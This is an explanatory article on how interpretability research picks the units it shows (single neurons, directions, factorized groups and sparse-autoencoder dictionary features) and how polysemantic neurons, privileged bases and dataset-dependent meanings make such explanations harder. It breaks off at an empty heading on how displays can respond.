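# Neurons, directions, factorized groups and dictionary features as the units shown in explanations of neural networks

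## What an explanation of a network displays

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the name of an object or the next word. It does this by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights fixed in training, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule. A common rule is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. People can read the input and the output, but the numbers in between have no obvious meaning. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers stand for and how they produce the output.

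An explanation of a network breaks a layer's numbers into pieces, shows how strong each piece is on a given input, and gives some idea of what each piece represents. The pieces can be single numbers (neurons), chosen mixtures of them (directions), sets of neurons that tend to be active together (factorized groups), or entries in a large vocabulary of patterns learned by a second, smaller network (dictionary features). The choice of pieces affects how much a viewer understands and whether that understanding is true of the network.

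### Activation vectors and bases

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. Each number is one neuron's activation, a measure of how strongly the neuron responds. A language model produces a separate activation vector for every token, which is a word or part of a word. An image network produces one for every position in a grid laid over the image. People cannot read these vectors directly. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an article on visualizing an image classifier, calls them "just vectors of unitless numbers".

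A vector of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a vector of 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions, with one axis per neuron. Writing a vector as (3, 1) means that it equals 3 times (1, 0) plus 1 times (0, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the basis, the building blocks used to describe the point. A different basis would describe the same point with different numbers. Researchers also use "basis" loosely for a set with more vectors than the space has dimensions, which can describe the same point in many ways. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet. The letters are a basis for English, but looking at common words gives a much better idea of what the language can express.

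The neuron axes matter to a network's computation in some parts of the network but not in others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains the difference for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each transformer layer contains a block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, that applies a nonlinear rule to each neuron separately. One such rule, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), the original point has coordinates of about 0.71 and 2.12, both positive, so applying ReLU along those axes would change nothing. Because the result depends on the choice of axes, researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages the features that a network represents to line up with neurons, according to *Toy Models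 of Superposition* (2022), a study of small artificial networks. The residual stream, a running total to which every transformer layer adds its output, has no step that singles out its axes, so there is less reason to expect one of its coordinates to mean anything alone.

### The layer as an interface

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), an article built around interactive diagrams, treats the choice of which units to show as a design question. It examines GoogLeNet, the image classifier that won a well-known competition in 2014. GoogLeNet runs the same detectors, or channels, at every position in the image, so a layer's output forms a cube of numbers whose axes are horizontal position, vertical position and channel. Each cell holds the activation of one neuron, meaning one detector at one position. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) specifies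 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels for mixed4d, the layer in the article's opening diagram. In that layer, one image therefore produces 196 activation vectors of 528 numbers each, or 103,488 neuron activations.

To make the numbers easier to understand, Olah and colleagues built a semantic dictionary, which pairs every neuron with a picture and sorts the neurons by how strongly they activate. The pictures come from feature visualization, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds strongly. A viewer who points at a dog's head sees pictures that look like a floppy ear, a snout or fur instead of index numbers. Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words because words lose information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Some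 patterns have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

Showing neurons as pictures does not reduce their number. A display of only the four strongest channels at each position of mixed4d would still hold 784 pictures for one layer and one image. Each neuron identifies both a detector and a position, but there are far too many neurons to show, so a designer may cut the cube of activations into fewer pieces. Cutting by position leaves 196 pieces, each combining all the detectors, so the viewer learns where something happened but not which detector was responsible. Cutting by channel leaves 528 pieces and loses the positions. Olah and colleagues thought even hundreds of channels could overwhelm a user. They also found it much less interesting to learn only that a floppy-ear detector helped to classify a Labrador than to learn where it fired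 as well.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" treats the choice of how to divide a network as part of the design, "an important interface decision". It describes an interface as a set of elements, each with some content, such as activations or attributions (estimates of how much a piece contributed to an output), a style of presentation, such as a picture or a heatmap, and a substrate, which is the layer on display and the "atoms" into which the designer has broken it. In the opening diagram, the layer is mixed4d and the atoms are its channels, each shown as a feature visualization. The diagram keeps the channels that bear on two competing classifications, and shows a heatmap of positions when the viewer points at a channel. Most of this would still work with different atoms. A semantic dictionary works with "any basis of activations", and the article also constructs smaller sets of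 atoms by matrix factorization.

These interfaces were demonstrations, and Olah and colleagues called them speculative. They picked GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so it is a favorable case for any display built on neurons. Even in GoogLeNet, they found some neurons that respond to a mixture of things.

Researchers still disagree about the basic units of a neural network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature" (neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits) and traces the confusion to a real dispute over the right level of analysis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that wrong assumptions about a network's basic units leave an analysis "doomed". Its example is a study of single neurons in a network that stores its information in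 subspaces not aligned with the neuron axes. Tools are already being built around particular units while the dispute continues. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes Neuronpedia as the only existing application its developers know of for exploring a network's representations interactively, and Neuronpedia centers on dictionary features, with neurons in a secondary role.

### The parts of a displayed unit

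A unit on a screen looks like one thing, but it has three parts. An equation from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, who decomposed a layer of a small language model, separates two of them. They approximate an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. Each f is a rule that reads a strength from the activation. Each d is the vector that the unit contributes back, multiplied by that strength. The remaining part appears nowhere in the equation: the examples, picture or label by which a viewer recognizes the unit.

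The rule for reading a neuron picks out one coordinate of the activation, and the vector the neuron contributes is that coordinate's axis. For a direction, the rule is a dot product, which multiplies the activation by the direction entry by entry and adds up the results. Somebody has to choose or learn the direction's entries, because they are not part of the network, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units researchers use in causal explanations.

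In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) find factorized groups by stacking many activation vectors into a matrix A and approximating it as A ≈ ZDᵀ. Each column of D is the vector that one group contributes, and Z holds the strengths. A fitting procedure finds D and Z together, so the strength of one group depends on which other groups can account for the same activation.

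The dictionary features of Bricken and colleagues come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. Its encoder computes each feature's activation, and its decoder contains the vector each feature contributes. The two halves have separate weights, so a feature's vector does not determine its activation. For example, a dictionary feature could contribute the vector (1, 0), the axis of the first neuron, while its encoder subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first and then applies ReLU. On the activation (2, 2), this feature has an activation of 0, while the first neuron, which has the same vector, has an activation of 2.

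A person or a language model usually writes a unit's label after looking at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes two ways to score the label. Researchers either ask raters whether the strongest examples fit it, or have a language model predict the unit's activations from the label and correlate the predictions with the real values. Both methods test how well the label describes the unit's reading rule, which determines how strongly each input activates it. A label can describe that rule correctly without describing how the unit's vector affects later layers.

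### One activation, four displays

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that some input produces the activation (2, 2). The table gives four ways to show it.

| Unit | Strength shown | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (2, 2) |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | 2.83 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2) |
| The group (1, 1) | 2 | 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) |
| A dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 | 0, 0 and 2.83 | 2.83 × (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2) |

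Dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1, and its reading is the dot product (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.83. The group points the same way but has a length of √2, so its weight is 2. The two values differ only because the vectors have different lengths, and a reader needs to know those lengths to compare strengths across two displays.

All four displays rebuild the activation exactly, but a viewer of the first would report two things going on in the layer, while a viewer of any other would report one. The numbers alone are no reason to prefer either report. The dictionary allows even more choices, because it has three vectors and a plane needs only two. For example, 1 of each neuron axis plus 1.41 of the diagonal also makes (2, 2). Bricken and colleagues settle such cases with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. The diagonal alone has the lowest penalty, 2.83, compared with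 3.41 for the three-way mixture and 4 for the two neuron axes. This penalty reflects the designers' preference for few active units, which may or may not match how the network works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the general point that learned features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity and remain underdetermined as mechanisms.

The direction and the dictionary feature look identical in the table, but they differ when the activation changes to (3, 1). The direction still reads (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and contributes (2, 2), which now leaves (1, −1) unexplained. A viewer who has only this reading cannot tell the two activations apart. In the dictionary, the description with the smallest total strength is 2 of the first neuron axis plus 1.41 of the diagonal, which rebuilds (3, 1) in full. A trained autoencoder only approximates this description.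 The same vector therefore has a strength of 2.83 in one display and 1.41 in the other, because the dictionary divides the activation among its features, while the direction is measured alone.

### What to ask of a unit

Exact arithmetic does not determine which units to display, so the choice has to depend on whether people can understand each unit, whether it is faithful to the network, whether the whole set covers everything the layer does, and whether the set is small enough to look at.

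Understanding is the easiest of these to test on people. Colin and colleagues count a unit in an image network as interpretable to the extent that viewers can find the pattern shared by the images that activate it most and then recognize that pattern in a new image. Bricken and colleagues ask that a description of when the unit is active make sense on diverse data, including examples chosen to test the description.

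A unit's activation can predict the presence of a concept even if the unit has no effect on what the network does. Barez and colleagues therefore include causation in their definition of a feature. Its activation must predict the presence of a concept, and raising or suppressing it must change the behavior associated with that concept. Bricken and colleagues also want a feature's downstream effects to match the description of when it is active.

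Coverage is a property of the whole set of units. The neurons of a layer always have it, because together they make up the activation. The single direction in the (3, 1) case did not cover the whole activation. For a learned dictionary, Bricken and colleagues use the language model's loss, its error in predicting text, to measure how much of the layer's function the features explain.

A complete trace of a network's arithmetic on one input is always available, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. Mueller and colleagues see the main trade-off between kinds of unit as one between how fine the units are and how many there are. Whole layers are few and opaque. Neurons are finer and more numerous, n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets,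 and there are infinitely many possible directions. Dictionaries can be very large too, and the biggest that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Only a few of a dictionary's features are meant to be active on any one input, so a viewer who wants to explain a single output has a short list to examine, but an auditor who wants to know everything the layer can represent must consider all 131,072.

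## Individual neurons

Neurons are the only units that come with the network, since a neuron's activation is a number that the network already computes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the formula for the MLP block of a transformer. Written neuron by neuron, it is

aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

MLP(x) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + c

Here x is the block's input vector, and σ is a nonlinear function, which in the GPT2 models is GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Neuron j has activation aⱼ, input weights wⱼ, a constant bⱼ and output weights uⱼ, and c is a constant vector for the whole block. The input weights and bⱼ determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what it adds to the rest of the network.

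### Neurons and other coordinates in a transformer

Researchers sometimes call any coordinate of any vector in a network a neuron. In a transformer, the word can refer to the hidden activations aⱼ of an MLP block, to the coordinates of the block's output, or to the coordinates of the residual stream. These are different quantities. In GPT2-medium, each of the 24 MLP blocks has 4,096 hidden activations, or 98,304 in all, but each block's output has 1,024 coordinates.

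If a block has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 1 and output weights (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −1), its output is 2 × (1, 1) + 0 × (0, 3) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 1). The first output coordinate is the sum of 2 from the first neuron and 1 from the third, and no neuron has an activation of 3. In GPT2-medium, each output coordinate sums contributions from 4,096 neurons, and the residual stream then adds the outputs of many blocks.

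*Toy Models of Superposition* uses "neuron" only for the coordinates of a privileged basis, which here are the hidden activations. Confusing these with the coordinates of MLP outputs can make a comparison misleading. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies had compared learned features with the output coordinates, and that switching to hidden activations cut the number of units needed to account for a behavior by a factor of about 100.

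### Why a neuron might mean something

In many parts of a network, the axes are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the start of a language model. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights applied to the embeddings by M⁻¹ changes the coordinates, but the model gives the same outputs because the two changes cancel. So there is no reason to expect a coordinate to mean more than any other direction.

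*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny network that shows how misleading individual neurons can be. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so the two hidden neurons have the values 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The network adds these values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs yes if the result is positive. The output is always correct, but each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees recovers x₁ and x₂ exactly, and a viewer who looked only at the original neurons would miss this very simple structure.

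This network has no nonlinear rule in its hidden layer. Adding a rule such as ReLU, whose result depends on the choice of axes, removes most of the freedom to change them. Reordering the neurons, or multiplying each by a positive number, still leaves the network's output unchanged if the next weights compensate, but a rotation changes it. This mathematical fact is the first premise of the argument for showing neurons.

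The second premise is that training responds by lining features up with the neuron axes. This is plausible, since ReLU can set one neuron's output to zero without affecting the others, but it needs evidence. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested it by training small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, with activation functions that act along axes other than the neurons'. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such axes. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the space of activations and counted how many activation vectors fell inside it at each angle.

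After training, the vectors clustered around the axes of the activation function, not the neuron axes. They did not do this in the untrained network. Bird had also left out the activation function just before the measured layer, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights, not from the function squashing its inputs. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity, and nothing about neurons as such, makes the neuron axes special. However, the networks were small and the alignment was uneven, with most of the data near some of the axes and almost none near many others.

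These premises imply only that neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to be meaningful. Activations can cluster around an axis without matching anything a person would recognize. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether neurons are interpretable, and stresses that features often don't align with such a basis.

Gurnee and colleagues give a rough idea of how far the argument applies to language models. They recorded every neuron's activation over 100 million tokens in five GPT2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other models' neurons, which shows how strong the best correlations would be if the neuron axes were not special. In GPT2-medium,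 only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) had correlations that exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average, compared with about 4 percent in GPT2-small.

These shared neurons usually had a clear interpretation. One fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical text. They also activated rarely but strongly. For the remaining neurons, the inputs to the nonlinearity typically followed a bell curve, as sums of many unrelated contributions tend to. The count probably underestimates how many neurons are meaningful, because two models could distribute the same computation across their neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold.

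### Coordinates of the MLP output and the residual stream

The argument fails for MLP outputs. The nonlinearity acts on the hidden activations, and the output weights then mix those activations. Later layers multiply the result by their own weight matrices, which could absorb a rotation just as the weights after a word embedding can. The same holds for the residual stream.

In practice, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out more than this reasoning suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which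 has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause. The extreme values remained when they removed the axis-dependent parts of the model's normalization step. Rotating a finished model barely changed its error, so the model did not depend on its original axes. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. It learned just as well, and the extreme values appeared along the axes in which the layers computed but not along those of the residual stream. This left Adam, the usual method for updating weights in training, as the main suspected cause, because it scales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small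 model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, had no privileged basis in its residual stream.

A residual-stream coordinate can therefore stand out for reasons unrelated to any concept. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied these coordinates individually and found that their activations are strongly continuous from layer to layer, even though the basis is not privileged. Since the residual stream is a running sum, one would expect similar continuity along any fixed direction, so this finding is only a weak reason to display individual coordinates.

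### Two early tests with random directions

Researchers had compared neurons with random directions well before the work on transformers, and the first two well-known comparisons seem to contradict each other.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activate single neurons with those that most activate random directions, using a network that read handwritten digits and AlexNet, a photo classifier. For the digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs shown for AlexNet also looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neuron axes were no better than random directions for inspecting a layer. They judged this by eye from a handful of images per direction, and did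 not report how often either kind of unit looked meaningful.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colors, mostly down to the pixel. Their units were channels. For each channel, they:

1. set a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions in the whole dataset;
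2. enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold;
3. divided the overlap between that area and a concept's area by the total area that the two cover, adding up over all relevant images.

A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since a channel and a concept that cover equal areas pass if about 8 percent of each area overlaps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

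They then took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognize places, and applied a random rotation, so that every new unit was a mixture of all the channels. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce the same answers. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found a drop in both. They also retrained a network's upper layers and found that accuracy was nearly the same on rotated activations (51.7 percent) as on unrotated ones (51.9 percent).

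Both results can be true, because a direction's top images don't reliably show how it responds to other images. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit whose top images look like a consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset it matches heads less well than the best single channel does. Szegedy and colleagues' method would have counted that unit as a success. About a fifth of the concepts still had a detector in the layer after the rotation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reconciles the two studies by reporting that, in its authors' experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

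The 80 percent figure is based on the number of distinct concepts, so ten units that all detect sky add only one to the total. It is therefore not the rate at which random directions fail. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that Network Dissection can only recognize concepts on its list and treats matching a concept as being interpretable. Later studies test interpretability directly on people. The limited list lowers the count for both neurons and rotated units, however. It could explain the whole gap only if the rotated units, unlike the neurons, detected mostly things missing from the list, which seems unlikely.

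The advantage of neurons also depends on how a network is trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0 to 50.5 percent, but the number of detectors dropped significantly. They guess that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### What neurons offer a display

Explanations that use neurons don't require training a second network and have no reconstruction error, the part of an activation that learned units do not reproduce. Arora and colleagues add that learned features are hard to track through a model's training without extra computation, whereas neurons exist from the start.

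The list of neurons is also the same for every input, so a viewer can compare how strongly neuron 55 responds to two photographs. The factorized groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* do not allow this comparison because each image needs its own set of groups.

This consistency ends when the network changes. The neuron at the same position in another model is unrelated, and further training can change what a neuron detects. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. Only 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept, so a display that kept the old labels would be wrong about many of them. One channel changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

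The number of neurons is a more immediate problem. GPT2-medium, a small model by current standards, produces about 98 million neuron activations for a text of 1,000 tokens. A display has to leave out nearly all of them, so it is incomplete. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) makes this objection in its title.

Some neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A viewer who sees only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of them is in the image.

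## Polysemanticity: units that respond to several things

The GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars is unit 55 of layer mixed4e. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use it as their example of a polysemantic neuron in *Zoom In*, an essay on how the neurons of an image network connect. They report that cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars activate it. They also consider whether cats and car fronts might share some subtle shape. If the neuron responded only to such a shape, its feature visualizations should show that shape, but they show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

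### A loose definition and a stricter one

Olah and colleagues define polysemantic neurons as those that "respond to multiple unrelated inputs", and they call a unit pure if it responds to only one thing. A researcher can apply this definition by looking at what activates the neuron.

Barez and colleagues ask for more. In their definition, a neuron is polysemantic if:

1. there are two distinct concepts, each with inputs on which the neuron's activation is large; and
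2. intervening on those activations changes the model's behavior associated with both concepts.

They use "concept" to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Their example of a neuron with a single meaning activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation moves the model's output toward or away from blue-related concepts.

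The pictures of neuron 55 satisfy the loose definition. The stricter one also requires showing that changing the neuron, for instance by setting it to zero on photographs of cats and of cars, makes the network worse at recognizing both. Suppose that later layers used neuron 55 to recognize cats but did not use it whenever a car was present. The neuron would then be polysemantic only in the loose sense. Someone using it to tell what was in a photograph would still have to allow for cars, but could leave it out when explaining why the network's output was "car".

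The stricter definition is more permissive in one respect, because it requires the concepts to be distinct but not unrelated. A dog's head facing left and a dog's head facing right could count as distinct. Neither definition specifies how large an activation must be, or how to decide whether two concepts are distinct or unrelated, so any count of polysemantic neurons depends on the researcher's choices.

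### What an active neuron tells a viewer

Suppose that a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 40 with cats and 60 with cars, and that neuron 55 is active on half of each (20 cat photographs and 30 car photographs) and on nothing else. If the neuron is active, the probability of a cat rises from 4 to 40 percent and the probability of a car from 6 to 60 percent. The activation is very informative, but it only narrows the content to "cat or car". In a collection from a traffic camera, with 500 cars and one cat, the same activation would almost certainly mean a car.

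The next layer takes input from many neurons, so the network has context that someone viewing a single neuron lacks. Suppose another neuron responded to cars and dogs, and each photograph showed only a cat, a car or a dog. Activity in both neurons would then indicate a car, activity in neuron 55 alone a cat, and activity in the other neuron alone a dog. A display that represents neuron 55 by one picture of a cat omits this context, so for a photograph of a car it would suggest that the network had detected a cat. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that its semantic dictionaries rely on neurons having a fairly consistent meaning across images, and argues that a trustworthy interface should not lead users to draw false conclusions from what it shows.

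The ambiguity grows when an explanation links units together. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

### Broad concepts

A neuron can respond to very different images and still have one meaning. GoogLeNet has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found that over three layers the network keeps separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, with each side inhibiting the other, and then combines the two. *Feature Visualization* shows another neuron that responds to many kinds of balls. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) calls such units multifaceted and gives the example of a grocery-store neuron that must activate for rows of produce or for a storefront.

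The dog-head neuron and neuron 55 both compute an "or", but the label "dog head" covers both of the first neuron's cases, so a viewer who reads it is right whichever way the dog faces. Readers can test a description by checking whether it helps them predict responses to anything new. With "balls", they can predict a response to kinds of ball that nobody has tried yet. They can't predict anything beyond cats and cars from "cats and cars", because it is only a list.

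A broad unit can also look polysemantic because the first guess at its concept was too narrow. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose picture suggests that it responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Further pictures, some without eyes, suggest that it responds mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activate it shows a spoon of similar texture and color, which would look like a second, unrelated meaning if the neuron were labeled "dog head".

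A concept, as Barez and colleagues use the term, does not need a human name, so two inputs may be linked even if we cannot see how. The pictures for neuron 55 make a hidden link unlikely, but such a link is much harder to rule out for a language model neuron with a puzzling list of top examples.

### Meanings that depend on the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found units whose apparent meaning changed with the text searched. They fed BERT, an early transformer from Google, 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence they took the final activation vector at a special marker that BERT places before the text. They then looked for the sentences with the highest value on one of the vector's 768 coordinates.

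The top sentences for neuron 221 shared a different pattern in each dataset, and any one dataset alone would have supported a confident label. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages began with a date and reported a historical event. In the top sentences from the novels, people took a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

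Pairs of annotators tested how general this was by looking for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set contained a unit's top-ranked sentences or randomly drawn ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

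The neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Random directions produced patterns just as often, so this average is not evidence that each neuron has 2.5 meanings. There was little reason to expect the neurons to do better than random directions, because they are coordinates of BERT's final output, not hidden activations of an MLP block.

Bolukbasi and colleagues blame the geometry of BERT's activations, along with some annotator error. Sentences from the four sources occupy different enough regions of the space that a linear classifier can tell most of the sources apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors with something in common, which differs from source to source. For two datasets compared on the same neuron, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped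 only 38 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the top ten from the pooled datasets would all have come from one dataset, hiding the pattern in the other.

A truly polysemantic neuron would also look different in different datasets. Neuron 55 would look like a cat detector on pet photographs and a car detector on street scenes. A pattern that changes between datasets is therefore compatible with both explanations. Pooling the datasets helps to tell them apart if the search goes below the top ten examples. Comparing the unit with random directions also helps. Pictures that do not come from any dataset are further evidence that neuron 55 is polysemantic.

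### Meanings that depend on strength

If a neuron had an activation of about 2 on sports news and about 5 on business news, you could tell the two topics apart by its activation level, but not by whether it was active. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue that many polysemantic units work roughly like this. They ran labeled texts through BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. For each unit and each class of text, they calculated the mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and assigned the class the range from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ.

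In one Llama unit, technology articles with activations near the middle of the range for that class were about computer chips. Articles near the top combined technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and articles near the bottom mentioned marathon runners and soldiers overseas. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the language model that identified the shared themes was given the class names and each article's position in the range.

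The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one class without affecting the others. They set units to zero either entirely or only when their activation fell within the target class's range. With GPT-2 on a dataset of encyclopedia topics, both methods removed most of the accuracy on the target class, which fell by 81 percentage points with whole units and 78 with ranges. Average accuracy on the other classes fell by 15.4 points with whole units but only 1.5 with ranges. With Llama on news articles, accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with whole units and 48 with ranges, so using ranges again did less damage but was far from affecting only the target class.

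The ranges also overlap, and how much depends on the model and the data. For BERT on the encyclopedia topics, 86 percent of the comparisons between two classes had an overlap below 25 percent. For Llama on texts sorted by emotion, only 4 percent had an overlap that low, and 42 percent had an overlap above 75 percent. At that level of overlap, a viewer who knew the exact strength would still have little idea which class was present.

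It is also unclear how many of these units are polysemantic. Haider and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic if it ranks in the top 30 percent by average absolute activation for more than one class. Their units are coordinates of a layer's output, and some such coordinates are known to take large values on all text. A coordinate like this would meet the criterion without responding to any particular class.

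A viewer can't use activation strength to tell which concept is present if both concepts can activate the unit strongly. The definition from Barez and colleagues describes this case, and a unit whose second concept appears only at low activations would not meet it.

### Units tied to a word

A language-model neuron that is active for "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers seems to combine two unrelated concepts. It may simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters in nine transformers with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, from a collection of text in which people had marked the sense of each word. They then compared MLP activations between pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither. From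 the average similarity S of each kind of pair they calculated

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

which is above zero when sharing only a word makes activations more alike than sharing only a meaning. R was positive at every layer they tested. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as one would expect if the model works out the intended sense along the way.

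A neuron is sense-blind if it responds about equally to both senses of a word. Replacing the activations of 142 such neurons in GPT-2 with their averages lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 0.07 on sentences with the first sense and raised it by 0.17 on sentences with the second. Replacing random neurons had effects at least as large. Replacing neurons selective for the second sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on that sense and by 0.10 on the first. Sense-blind neurons therefore look polysemantic judging by their inputs, but they show little sign of the effects on both concepts that the stricter definition requires. If a neuron responds only to the word "bank", in either sense, its accurate label is "the word 'bank'" rather than "finance" or "rivers".

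This confusion accounts for only part of the polysemanticity that researchers measure. Among inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score to account for neurons that detect word forms, only 6.5 to 10.4 percent of the neurons flagged as polysemantic were no longer flagged. They regard this as a lower bound, because the correction covered only the 50 clearest form detectors for each word.

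Dictionary features have the same problem. Between 18 and 36 percent of the features active for an ambiguous word, depending on the model and layer, did not distinguish its senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. One GPT-2 feature has an automatic label on Neuronpedia that begins "intensifying adjectives", yet it did not distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". It was also active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it is not tied to any particular word. That makes it better evidence of a bad label than of a feature that encodes lexical form, which is how Ait Hou and Hwa interpret it.

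### How displays can respond

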